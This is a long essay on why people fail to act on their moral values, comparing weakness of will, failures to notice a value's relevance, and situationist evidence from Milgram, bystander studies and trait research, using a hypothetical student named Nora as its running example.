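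The numbers are made up, but they show how a person could sincerely decide one thing and reliably do another. This is akrasia only if Nora also keeps judging that she should refuse while her wants change. If her judgment changes too, she has only changed her mind. For this reason, Mele separates wanting from judging, and Julia Haas has more recently modelled weakness of will as a conflict between decision systems. But wanting and judging can be separated too far. If a want that has nothing to do with what Nora thinks is worth doing still moves her, we may doubt that she acted freely, and if she didn't, her act was compulsion rather than weakness.

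Acting against one's judgment is also not always a moral failure, because the judgment may be wrong. Huckleberry Finn would have behaved worse if his will had been stronger. He believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. The same is true of Neoptolemus, an example Aristotle takes from a play by Sophocles. Odysseus persuades him to tell a lie, but he goes back on it because he takes pleasure in telling the truth.

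### Holton's alternative

Richard Holton thinks most of this debate is about the wrong thing. In 1999 he argued that weakness of will is a failure to keep one's resolutions, and that it has no necessary connection with judgments about what is best. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention a person forms to resist desires she expects to have later. She shows weakness of will if she unreasonably gives up the resolution because of those desires. Someone who resolves to run tomorrow and then breaks a leg is not weak-willed for staying at home.

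Suppose a smoker thinks it would be best to quit but has never resolved to. When she lights a cigarette, she acts against her judgment, but she isn't weak-willed in Holton's sense because she has no resolution to break. If she instead resolves on New Year's Eve to quit, but on 3 January a craving leads her to decide that quitting isn't so important after all, she can smoke without acting against her judgment, since she now thinks smoking is best. She is still weak-willed, because she gave up her resolution in response to the kind of craving she made it to resist.

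Holton originally claimed that this was also what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". To test the claim, May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, gave each of 97 people one of four short stories and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the main character had displayed weakness of will. A dieter who ate doughnuts against both his judgment and his plan scored 5.57 on average. A married woman who planned and had an affair she thought was wrong scored 4.29. A boy who decided to play football although he thought he shouldn't, and then lost his nerve, scored 4.19. A woman who went against neither her judgment nor her plans scored 3.08.

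Both kinds of failure count, but most people don't use the term confidently when only one is present. May and Holton accepted that Holton had been wrong about ordinary usage. In a later experiment, they found that people were more willing to see weakness of will when the character gave in to something bad, such as picking fights with immigrant children, than when he went to watch a movie. These results concern the meaning of a phrase, but Holton's distinction is useful whatever we call its two halves. It separates failing to turn a judgment into an intention, as the smoker who never resolves to quit does, from failing to turn an intention into action, as the smoker who gives in on 3 January does.

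### Changing intentions and changing behaviour

Psychologists have measured the second of these failures far more often than the first. People's intentions correlate at about 0.53 with their later behaviour, according to a review that McDermott (2016) cites, but a correlation cannot show that the intentions caused the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to either a treatment that clearly strengthened their intentions or a control group. They looked at how much behaviour changed.

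Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of the control group, but did more than about 64% of it.

Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions control behaviour less than the correlational studies had suggested, which may be too pessimistic. If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, and the relation were linear, a rise of 0.66 in intention should produce a rise of 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 in behaviour, almost exactly the 0.36 that Webb and Sheeran found. Webb and Sheeran also included only experiments in which intentions had risen significantly. This favours studies that happened to overestimate the rise, so the drop from 0.66 to 0.36 is probably somewhat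 exaggerated.

The experiments show that people often come to intend something and then don't do it, but not how often this happens because the will failed. Some people forget what they intended, which is one problem that if–then plans are supposed to solve. Others never get the chance to act, and others find a good reason not to. Holton would call only a fraction of all these people weak-willed. Webb and Sheeran also did not select experiments for their moral content.

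### Failures without a struggle

The main difficulty for this explanation is that many people who fail to act on their values don't seem to be fighting any temptation. Most of the Amsterdam students wrote the invitation after several minutes alone, with little to gain except a hint of paid work. It is hard to find a desire that could have affected them the way alcohol does.

A defender could reply that people also give in to avoid discomfort, which Aristotle calls "softness", and that refusing a stern man in a suit is uncomfortable. She could add, with Austin, that people can give in calmly. Both replies are fair, but a person's struggle beforehand and regret afterwards are our best evidence that she made the judgment at all. Without them, an observer can't easily tell a weak-willed person from one who never thought about the matter or didn't care.

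Research on self-control raises a related doubt. The *Stanford* entry cites work suggesting that people with a reputation for strong self-control rarely have to resist temptation, because their habits and how they direct their attention prevent it. If so, good conduct usually doesn't depend on resisting temptation, and failures to act well may often have causes other than a weak will.

On this explanation, Nora knew when she sat down to write that she ought to refuse, and she could have refused. She wrote the invitation because at that moment she wanted the researcher's good opinion, or an end to an awkward conversation, more than she wanted to do what she thought right. If she had decided on the way to his office to say no, she was also weak-willed in Holton's sense. We would expect her to feel uneasy while writing and to regret it that evening. If she wrote it cheerfully and had no regrets,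 she probably never judged that she ought to refuse, as this explanation requires.

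## Second explanation: the value is not brought to bear

People who act against their values without any sign of a struggle may not have noticed that those values applied. Honesty guides a choice only if the person sees that the choice involves honesty, which isn't always obvious. On this explanation, most failures happen before the person has made any moral judgment. She sincerely holds the value and has the willpower to act on it, but she is thinking about something else.

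This would explain why people often feel no conflict at the time and are surprised when someone later points out what they did. It would also explain why the Amsterdam forecasters were so wrong. They read a description of the situation and had to say what they would do, which made the moral problem the obvious thing to think about. The students in the laboratory, however, had to write a text and fit adjectives into it. Aristotle thought that strong desire could make a person lose hold of the belief that a value applies to the case in front of him. But if people often never form that belief, we can explain why they lack it without appealing to strong desire.

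### Where a value can drop out

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest argued that moral judgment is only one of four things that moral action requires. Darnell and colleagues compare his model with accounts of practical wisdom because in both, moral action depends on several abilities.

| Component | What it requires | How Nora could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Noticing that a choice affects other people, and how | She thinks about the wording and not about the volunteers |
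| Judgment | Working out which option is right | She decides that the research justifies the harm |
| Motivation | Putting what is right ahead of other things one wants | She would rather keep the researcher's respect |
| Implementation | Carrying out the decision when it is difficult | She goes to refuse and loses her nerve |

Rest did not think that people go through the components in a fixed order. Someone who realises how awkward it would be to refuse may go back and decide that nobody will really be hurt. Rest also thought that a person could be good at one component and poor at another. Kohlberg's interviews tested only judgment, because the interviewer described Heinz's dilemma and people did not have to notice it themselves. A person could reason at a high stage about every dilemma in the interviews and still fail to notice most of the dilemmas in her own life.

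The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley divided the early part of the process more finely. In 1970 they proposed that a bystander helps in an emergency only if she completes five steps: she has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know how to help, and act. Suppose a man is lying in a doorway. A woman who cares about helping others may be looking at her phone, think he is asleep, or assume somebody has already called an ambulance. In each case she never considers what to do, so she doesn't bring her value to bear. If she wants to help but doesn't know how, she has brought her value to bear and lacks a skill. Only at the last step could her failure be weakness of will. Latané and Darley wanted to explain why people help less when others are present, but someone who is alone can also fail at any of these steps.

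Small lapses add up in a sequence like this. Suppose a caring person gets each decision right 80% of the time, provided she got the earlier ones right. She then helps on 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of occasions. With a perfect will, she would always act once she knew how, but the figure would rise only to 41%. If she instead always got the first three decisions right, it would rise to 64%. These numbers are invented, and the will would matter more if people failed at the last decision much more often than at the others.

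### Murdoch and McDowell on seeing what matters

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch thought that her colleagues paid too much attention to moments of choice. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she argued that our choices are mostly settled before we make them, because we can choose only among the options we see, and vanity, anxiety and resentment distort what we see. In her best-known example, a woman behaves impeccably towards her daughter-in-law but privately thinks her common, noisy and childish. She suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, and makes herself look again. Gradually she comes to find the younger woman spontaneous and refreshingly youthful. Murdoch thinks she has done something morally important, even though her outward behaviour hasn't changed.

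The example also helps answer the complaint that this explanation excuses people too easily. Nora can't decide on the spot to notice something she hasn't noticed, but she may still be responsible for having spent years focusing closely on what impressive people thought of her and hardly thinking about people she would never meet.

John McDowell made the idea more exact in two papers of 1978 and 1979. On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in particular situations. Suppose someone is looking forward to a party when he learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. A self-controlled person weighs the party against the friend and chooses the friend. A virtuous person may like parties just as much, but once he sees what his friend needs, he no longer counts the party as a reason to leave him. In McDowell's terms, the competing reason is "silenced"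 rather than outweighed.

It follows from McDowell's view that anyone who sees a situation exactly as a virtuous person would will also act as that person would. The weak-willed person sees something similar, but desire clouds his view. McDowell defends a version of Socrates' claim that virtue is knowledge, although the knowledge he means is more like good eyesight than a set of principles.

Silencing seems too strong to many philosophers. A soldier who rightly holds a dangerous position surely has some reason to run, since he may well die if he stays. McDowell can accept that the soldier loves his life and knows what he stands to lose, but must deny that this gives the soldier any reason to leave now. McDowell's view is also hard to test. If every failure to act proves that the person did not fully see what the situation required, failures to act can't be evidence for the view. We need another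 way to find out, or control, what people had in mind.

### Bringing a value to mind

Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland tried to control whether people brought a value to bear on a choice. *Motivated decision-making* (2002) reports six studies of how values affect choices. In some of them, the researchers used a seemingly unrelated task to make people think of environmental values (priming), then let them choose between products such as television sets, some better for the environment than others. After priming, people paid more attention to the environmental information, gave it more weight and made greener choices, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves. Elsewhere in the series, people whose altruistic values were central to how they saw themselves donated in keeping with those values when the researchers had made them focus on themselves.

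A value therefore had to be both central and active to affect behaviour. Reminding people of a peripheral value did not help, and neither did holding a central value that nothing had called to mind. This may partly explain why questionnaires predict behaviour so modestly. Answering a questionnaire about a value activates it, but people get no such reminder when they are in the shop.

Activating one value can also suppress an opposing one. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found that people primed with achievement did better at a word puzzle and were less helpful to the experimenter, while priming with benevolence had the opposite effects. Sanderson and McQuilkin's *Summary of published research* reports that, among the 112 students in the experiment, those who had memorised words such as "forgiving" and "helpful" volunteered about an hour for future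 research, compared with about 30 minutes for those who had memorised words such as "ambitious" and "successful" and about 40 minutes for a control group. If Nora's researcher talks about how important his study is and how well she writes, he may be making it harder for her to think about the volunteers.

Priming studies have a poor record, however. Since about 2011 psychologists have failed to reproduce many well-known results, including the finding that words like "succeed" make people do better at word puzzles, which Maio and colleagues cite as a precedent. A 1973 experiment that Frost (2006) describes suggests that an active value isn't enough. Seminary students passed an ill man on their way to give a talk. Those who were going to speak about the Good Samaritan were not reliably more likely to stop than those with another topic. The parable is a strong reminder of the value of helping,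 but some of the students may not have connected it with the man.

### Connecting the value with the act

In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue that a value can motivate an act only through a belief that links the two. Someone who cares about nature will want an electric car if she thinks electric cars are better for the environment, and will dislike them if she thinks they are worse. To test this, the researchers measured the values of 1,724 people and gave them three stories, each ending in a choice. Some people read a version in which the act served a particular value, some read one in which it went against that value, and some read a neutral version. In one story, the choice was whether to hire an immigrant for a computing job. The applicant had suffered discrimination in one version and faced accusations of sexual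 harassment in another, while the neutral version mentioned neither.

The table shows how much more favourably people rated the act, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point of importance they gave to the value.

| Act and value | Act serves the value | Neutral | Act goes against the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring the applicant (justice and equality for all) | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
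| Sharing a ride with a stranger (personal safety) | 0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Taking a training course (following rules) | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

People who cared more about justice were keener than others to hire the man in one version and less keen in another. The neutral column shows that people supply a link themselves when nobody gives them one. Evidently, most people assumed that riding with a stranger is risky.

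The study measured opinions and intentions about imaginary choices, so it can't show what people would do in real ones. The versions also contained different facts, and people who care about justice can be expected to respond to an accusation of harassment. Nora, by contrast, would have all the facts but fail to connect them with her value.

Another experiment that Ponizovskiy and colleagues discuss comes closer to this. Thinking about discrimination against women had a larger effect on whether people went on to discriminate than thinking about discrimination against left-handed people did, although they considered both equally unfair. People seem to apply a value more readily after thinking about a typical example of it. Most of us probably picture someone being lured into danger by a stranger on a dark street, not by a cheerful invitation to take part in a university study.

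People may also miss unusual cases because they have rarely had to think about their values. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. When they asked people to analyse their reasons for their values, people's ratings of how important those values were changed. This suggests that people did not have good reasons ready, since going over such reasons should have left the ratings much the same. As Frost explains, the ratings did not change in this way when the researchers had first given people supporting arguments. Maio and Olson think that values get their importance from strong feelings and from memories of having acted on them. Nora may be completely sincere and still never have asked herself what counts as luring someone.

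Building up reasons for a value seems to protect it against argument. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found in *The vulnerability of values to attack* that people who had first worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. It is less clear whether building up reasons also helps people act on a value. In *Motivating Reasons*, Korver had some of 72 participants write down reasons for their environmental values and found no significant effect on how much time they offered for picking up litter. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

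### Ethical fading

A person can also recognise a moral issue at first and then lose sight of it. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) argues that people deceive themselves in ways that make the moral side of a decision fade while the rest stays in view. Euphemisms contribute to this, such as calling an experiment "exciting" when it made people panic, and so do small steps that each look much like the one before. People also misjudge who is causing a harm, and they can't look at their own conduct from outside. Tenbrunsel and Messick think ethics training that ignores these processes will have little effect, because learning to reason about dilemmas is of little use to someone who sees only a business decision.

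In *Stumbling into bad behavior*, Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which some participants faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement and others faced no penalty. Those who faced the fine cheated more. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue that people without a fine saw an ethical question, while those with one saw a financial question and worked out whether cheating was worth the price. Changing a game's name can have a similar effect. According to Sanderson and McQuilkin, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game". Such a label may bring a value to mind, but it may also change what players expect from each other.

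Fading could also help explain why people don't learn from their failures. Tenbrunsel told Notre Dame News that people expect to behave ethically, don't, and afterwards believe they did. Nora, for example, won't remember the invitation as a moral failure if she never saw it as a moral matter.

### When people would rather not notice

Tenbrunsel and Messick call fading a form of self-deception, which invites an objection. If Nora fails to see what she is doing because seeing it would be inconvenient, then the real cause is what she wants, and not noticing is only how she gets it. *Self-serving justifications* distinguishes wrongdoers whose attention has drifted from those who knowingly bend the rules, and concentrates on the second group. There is also evidence that what we notice depends on what we would like to be true. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, describes a study in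 which people's beliefs about whether a voice was their own depended on how they felt about themselves at the time.

This would not have troubled Murdoch, who thought selfishness was the main reason we see so badly. A defender can add that someone who looks away from the harm soon enough never judges that she ought to refuse, so she isn't weak-willed in Davidson's sense. The defender can also say that making the harm harder to ignore might still stop her.

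But the objection does limit how much innocent oversight can explain. A shopkeeper who is careless with change will give customers too much about as often as too little. If his mistakes nearly always favour him, he isn't just careless. In the same way, people who overlooked moral considerations only by accident would overlook those that favour them as often as those that go against their interests. Yet most of us forget what we owe other people more often than what they owe us. Whether someone who keeps avoiding unwelcome considerations really holds the value may depend on how much effort the avoidance takes.

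Nora knew that the experiment would probably harm people, because the researcher told her so. But she may not have recognized that writing the invitation was itself a way of luring people into danger. She may have seen it as a writing task for a man she respected, and the study as his responsibility. If so, she thought of the volunteers only as readers to win over while she looked for the right adjectives. She felt no unease as she wrote, and she would be horrified if a friend asked her that evening whether she had warned the volunteers.

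This explanation probably doesn't fit all the students in Amsterdam, because they had time alone to think it over. But most of those who reported the study had written the invitation first, and some of them may have realized what they were doing only after they had finished.

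## Third explanation: the situation outweighs character

Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain conduct better than character traits do. Weakness of will and inattention are failures within a person, and situationists think we focus too much on such internal causes and too little on the person's surroundings. They can accept that people sincerely hold moral values, but they say that whether people act on those values depends largely on circumstances nobody would mention in a moral argument, such as running a few minutes late or having other people within earshot.

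### Children, shocks and seizures

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, seemingly without being caught. Children could change their answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their results in athletic contests, or keep coins that came with a puzzle. A child who cheated in one setting was only a little more likely than others to cheat in another, with an average correlation of about 0.23 across different kinds of test. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, that correlation means 62 of every 100 who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 38 of every 100 who did not cheat on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded in 1928 that children learn to be honest in particular settings and do not have a general trait of honesty.

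The psychologist Walter Mischel drew on such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He estimated that scores on a personality questionnaire typically correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation.

By then situationists also had a much more dramatic result. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) told each of 40 men to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks, moving up one switch after each mistake on a 30-switch generator. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Twenty-six men continued to the last switch, and 14 stopped before it. The Open University describes many of the men who obeyed as visibly uncomfortable, and some laughed uncontrollably, probably from anxiety.

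Milgram then varied the experiment. In the version that philosophers discuss most, the learner screamed in agony and demanded to be let out, and 65% of the men still went to 450 volts. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about one in five did. When two experimenters contradicted each other, nobody reached 450 volts, and nearly everyone stopped immediately. Milgram recruited similar men for all these versions, so differences in character can hardly explain a range from 65% to zero.

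In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) studied a failure to act that involved no orders. They put 72 students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One belonged to a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Some students believed that nobody else could hear him, and others believed that one or four other students could too.

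| Others who could supposedly hear | Students | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The researchers also gave the students personality scales, including one for social responsibility, and asked about their backgrounds. Of the 16 measures, only the size of the community where a student grew up correlated with how fast she reported the seizure. With that many measures, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck.

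The students who did nothing often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help him when the experiment ended. Students in the larger groups remembered thinking that others were listening, but felt this hadn't affected what they did. If people don't notice this influence, they can't easily correct for it.

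In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students, one at a time, to give a talk in a neighbouring building. An assistant told some that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, as did ten of the 22 in a moderate hurry, but only one of the ten who were late. The students' answers to questionnaires about why and how they were religious did not predict who would help.

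The experiment is less conclusive about whether the topic of the talk affected helping than people often assume. Ten of the 19 students who were about to speak about the Good Samaritan helped (53%), compared with six of the 21 who were going to speak about jobs (29%). Chance could easily produce such a difference among 40 people, but the parable could also have had a sizeable effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

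### Harman and Doris against broad traits

Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue against virtue ethics, the approach to moral philosophy that starts from good character. Christian Miller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), reconstructs their argument in two stages. First, if most people had a trait such as compassion, careful experiments would show most of them behaving compassionately across a wide range of situations. The experiments don't show this, so most people don't have the trait. Second, the absence of such traits is a problem for any moral theory that relies on them to explain what people do, as Harman and Doris think Aristotle's does.

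The traits in question are "global" ones, which a person shows both repeatedly in the same kind of situation and across very different kinds. Harman and Doris accept that a person may behave the same way whenever the same situation recurs. They object only to the claim that people show such traits across very different kinds of situation.

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, opens with a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin at a phone booth in a shopping plaza. An accomplice dropped a folder of papers in front of people who had just made a call. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Doris is troubled that a dime made a difference, because a compassionate person would respond to the other person's need, which was the same in both cases. The experiment does not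 show that people are callous, since most of the callers who found a dime helped.

He suggests that people have "local" traits rather than global ones. Someone might reliably help pick up dropped papers after finding a dime, and reliably walk past when she hasn't found one. Her character would then be a collection of narrow dispositions, some good and some bad, with no general compassion behind them.

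Later researchers had trouble repeating the dime result, and such a large effect from ten cents is suspicious. But the argument doesn't depend on one experiment, and Doris has a good answer to philosophers who defend virtue as a matter of perception rather than behaviour. A follower of McDowell could say that the hurried seminarians saw the man's need but that time pressure overrode it. Doris replies that hurry seems to have kept some of them from noticing that he needed help. If so, moral perception depends on the situation as much as action does.

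His reply also brings this explanation closer to the previous two. Hurry may keep a person from noticing, as the second explanation says, or it may make stopping so unwelcome that she goes against her own judgment, as the first says. A situationist can accept either account of what happens in her head, but he disagrees about why one person stopped and another did not, because he attributes that difference to their schedules.

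Doris illustrates the gap between values and behaviour with an example. You are married and sincerely value fidelity, but while your spouse is away, a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner. You go if you trust your character, but if you have learned from Milgram, you stay at home because you doubt that you will act on your values after some wine. People who trust their character may be overconfident. When Milgram asked people to predict the highest shock they would give, the average answer was around 150 volts and nobody expected to pass 300. In the version of the experiment where the learner screamed, participants went up to 360 volts on average.

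Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character. He thought that we believe in it because of the "fundamental attribution error", our tendency to explain what people do by what they are like and to overlook their circumstances. Psychologists inferred this error from laboratory experiments, and Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that it pervades our everyday judgments of people. Even if it did, mistakes in how we attribute traits would not prove that people have none.

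### How much situations explain

Part of the situationists' case is that traits correlate only weakly with single acts. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer asked how large the effects of situations are on the same scale. They converted the results of several experiments into correlations, including Milgram's and the seizure and seminarian experiments. The correlations were between about 0.36 and 0.42. Each situation therefore explained less than a fifth of the variance in behaviour, even though the experiments became famous for their striking results. If traits leave more than 90% of the variance unexplained, we can't conclude that situations explain the rest.

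In a 2011 meta-analysis of a broader set of bystander experiments, with more than 7,700 participants in total, Peter Fischer and colleagues found a smaller effect. The presence of others reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 if the two groups are of equal size. That is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 given earlier for the correlation between a value and one particular kind of behaviour. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them as emergencies more easily.

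This comparison is fair up to a point. A correlation reflects only differences between people or between conditions, so it misses any pressure that affects everybody equally. If all the men in one of Milgram's experiments had gone to 450 volts, no trait could have correlated with their obedience, and neither could anything about the room, which was the same for all of them. We would still think the situation had a great deal to do with their obedience.

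### Bystanders on camera

In the seizure experiment, each subject was alone and could hear the victim but not see how anyone else was reacting. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 surveillance camera clips of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. These ranged from animated disagreements to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm things down or help the victim, such as stepping between two people or pulling an attacker away. The rate did not differ reliably between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

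In the same footage, an average of 16.29 bystanders were present and 3.76 of them, or 23%, intervened. More than three quarters did nothing that the researchers counted as help, so the footage is not a clear refutation of the bystander experiments.

Both figures can be true because a victim needs only one helper. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

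1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote. With their percentages, a victim with a single listener has an 85% chance of getting help before the seizure ends. The chance is 86% with two listeners who each respond 62% of the time, and 84% with five who each respond 31% of the time. Each student became much less likely to help as the group grew, but the victim's chance of getting help before the seizure ended barely changed. He would have had to wait longer in a larger group, though, because after 45 seconds a single listener had helped in about half the cases and a group of five in none.

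For 16 bystanders who each act 23% of the time, the formula gives a more than 98% chance that at least one will act, above the 90.9% that Philpot and colleagues observed. Some of the difference must come from clips with few bystanders, since the number of bystanders varied widely. Bystanders also don't act independently. They arrive in groups of friends, and one person who steps forward may encourage another or make further help unnecessary. Some conflicts probably drew in many bystanders while others drew in none, as a situationist would expect.

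Fear of injury may keep some people from intervening, though the risk appears to be lower than they think. In *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied 337 people who only tried to calm a conflict. Twelve of them (3.6%) were physically attacked, usually with a single blow or a few shoves.

The 77% who did not act is not a measure of how many people failed to live by their values. Once four people are separating two drunks, a fifth who keeps walking is not failing to live by his concern for others. Some who seemed to do nothing may have shouted or called the police, which silent footage can't show. But the researchers counted even a calming gesture as help, and nearly all the places they filmed were city centres with bars and shops, so the rate may be different elsewhere. The footage also doesn't show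 what anyone's values were. It does show that victims often get help, contrary to the public story of the apathetic crowd, but not whether each bystander would have done more if he had been alone.

### Other readings of Milgram

People who saw Milgram's results as proof of blind obedience assumed that his subjects believed they were hurting someone and did it because an authority told them to. Later researchers have questioned both assumptions.

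The historian of psychology Gina Perry and her co-authors reported in 2020, using Milgram's archive, that men who were convinced the shocks were real tended to stop earlier than men who had doubts. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, a little over half of the participants said they had fully believed the learner was in pain. They answered after learning that the shocks were fake, and a man who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say he had suspected a trick. Still, some of the 65% were probably not acting against their values, because they thought nobody was suffering.

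Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the men continued because they believed in science and wanted to contribute to it, not simply because they were following orders. The experimenter had four set phrases for anyone who hesitated, and only the last, which told the man he had no other choice, was a direct order. In Jerry Burger's partial repetition of the experiment in 2009, nobody who heard that phrase continued. The phrases that appealed to the needs of the experiment were more effective. On this reading, the men acted on one value at the expense of another, a little like Heinz. It would also explain why the men stopped obeying when two experimenters quarrelled, since they could no longer tell how to help the research.

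The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver emphasise a more ordinary explanation, that people in these experiments are confused and dread the embarrassment of making a scene, without realising how strongly that dread affects them. A student who hears a seizure and worries about looking foolish fits this well. Few of us have much practice in telling a scientist that he is doing wrong, so embarrassment can hold us back even when a stranger's life is at stake.

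All three readings bring beliefs, values or fears back into the explanation. The situation still matters a great deal, but its effect depends on how people interpret it. This weakens Harman's suggestion that there may be no such thing as character more than it weakens Doris's view. Doris never denied that people have motives, and only doubted that those motives amount to compassion or honesty.

### Adding up acts

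Another reply goes back to Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers who compare one act with one other act are asking too much of a trait, just as a teacher would be who judged a pupil's arithmetic by a single sum. Suppose that any two acts correlate *c* with each other, and that we add up *k* acts for each child and compare the total with the total of *k* different acts. The two totals correlate

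*kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

The middle column of the table follows from this formula with *c* = 0.23. The right-hand column shows how well the same record predicts one further act. It uses the earlier formula for a value and a set of acts, with *r* and *c* both equal to 0.23.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with another record of the same length | Correlation with one further act |
| --- | --- | --- |
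| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

After watching a child face 20 temptations, we can predict quite accurately how honest that child will be, compared with others, over the next 20. So Hartshorne and May's own data are compatible with a general difference in honesty between children, even though Hartshorne and May concluded otherwise. But the correlation with behavior in a single new temptation, shown in the right-hand column, never rises above √0.23, or 0.48, so however long we watch a child, we remain unsure what that child will do the next time.

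A situationist can accept all of this, because the totals show only that some children are consistently more honest than others, not that any of them is honest. A child could rank near the top year after year and still cheat on every fourth test. Aristotle's virtuous person is supposed to do the right thing on the particular occasion when it counts, and an average hides what someone did on any one occasion.

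More recent studies of cheating support a role for character. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour and found less of it among people who scored high on Honesty-Humility, one of six broad personality traits. The much smaller Amsterdam experiment had found no such link. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain, in situations that either encouraged or discouraged it. Both personality and situation predicted who cheated, but the influence of personality depended on the situation, and data from another 5,757 people supported this.

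### If–then profiles

That last result suggests that a person's character might lie partly in how her behaviour changes with the situation. Mischel came to think so too. In 1973 he complained that readers had taken his book to mean that people have no consistencies. He, Yuichi Shoda and colleagues later observed children at a summer treatment camp and recorded how each behaved when another child teased or approached them, or when an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall but in different situations. One might lash out when a peer teased him and take warnings from adults calmly, while another did the reverse. These patterns were fairly stable over the weeks for some kinds of behaviour.

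Mischel and Shoda describe such a pattern as a set of if–then statements, such as "if a peer teases him, then he shouts." They explain it by a stable network of beliefs, goals and feelings that different situations activate in different ways. People differ in which situations they treat as the same. Someone who is criticized at the office and at the bowling alley may become defensive in both places, and an observer who sorts situations by location will miss that criticism is the common factor.

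*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reports how much such patterns matter for five broad traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Among Dutch and Italian students who rated themselves in a range of situations, three sources each accounted for about 12% of the variance: stable differences between people, differences between situations that affected everyone alike, and each person's own pattern across situations. A later Dutch study that added reports from peers attributed about 20% to the personal patterns. Averaging a person's ratings across situations would hide these patterns, since someone who is gentle in quarrels and ruthless at games can have the same average as someone who is the other way round. These figures describe ratings of personality, not observed moral conduct.

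This theory helps virtue ethics less than some philosophers have hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Harman and Doris could accept nearly all of it. A stable profile can be thoroughly bad, or as narrow as Doris's local traits. Miller's entry also quotes the psychologist John Johnson, who complained that the theory restates common sense about desires and beliefs in jargon. But the theory does add a check that common sense tends to neglect, which is to observe a person in the same situations again to see whether her inconsistency is random or characteristic of her.

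### Traits as distributions

In studies published in 2001, William Fleeson had people carry small computers for about two weeks and report several times a day how they had been behaving, such as how talkative or hard-working they had been. Nearly everyone behaved in nearly every way at some point, and a typical person varied about as much from hour to hour as people differ from each other. Yet a person's average over some of the reports very closely matched their average over the rest. Fleeson concluded that a trait is a distribution of behaviour, with a centre and a spread, and that situationists and trait psychologists had each been describing one part of it.

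Suppose two people's honesty is scored from 1 to 7 on each occasion. One averages 5 and the other 4, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve and the occasions are independent, the more honest person scores higher on a single occasion only about 68% of the time, so someone who saw them together once could easily misjudge which is more honest. Over 25 occasions, the more honest person has the higher average about 99% of the time.

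Fleeson measured traits such as extraversion, where a wide spread in behavior is not a problem. With a moral value, the lower end of the distribution matters more. If a man is honest with his wife on 364 days of the year and deceives her about something serious on the other, his average is high, but the deception would matter more to her.

### Mixed traits

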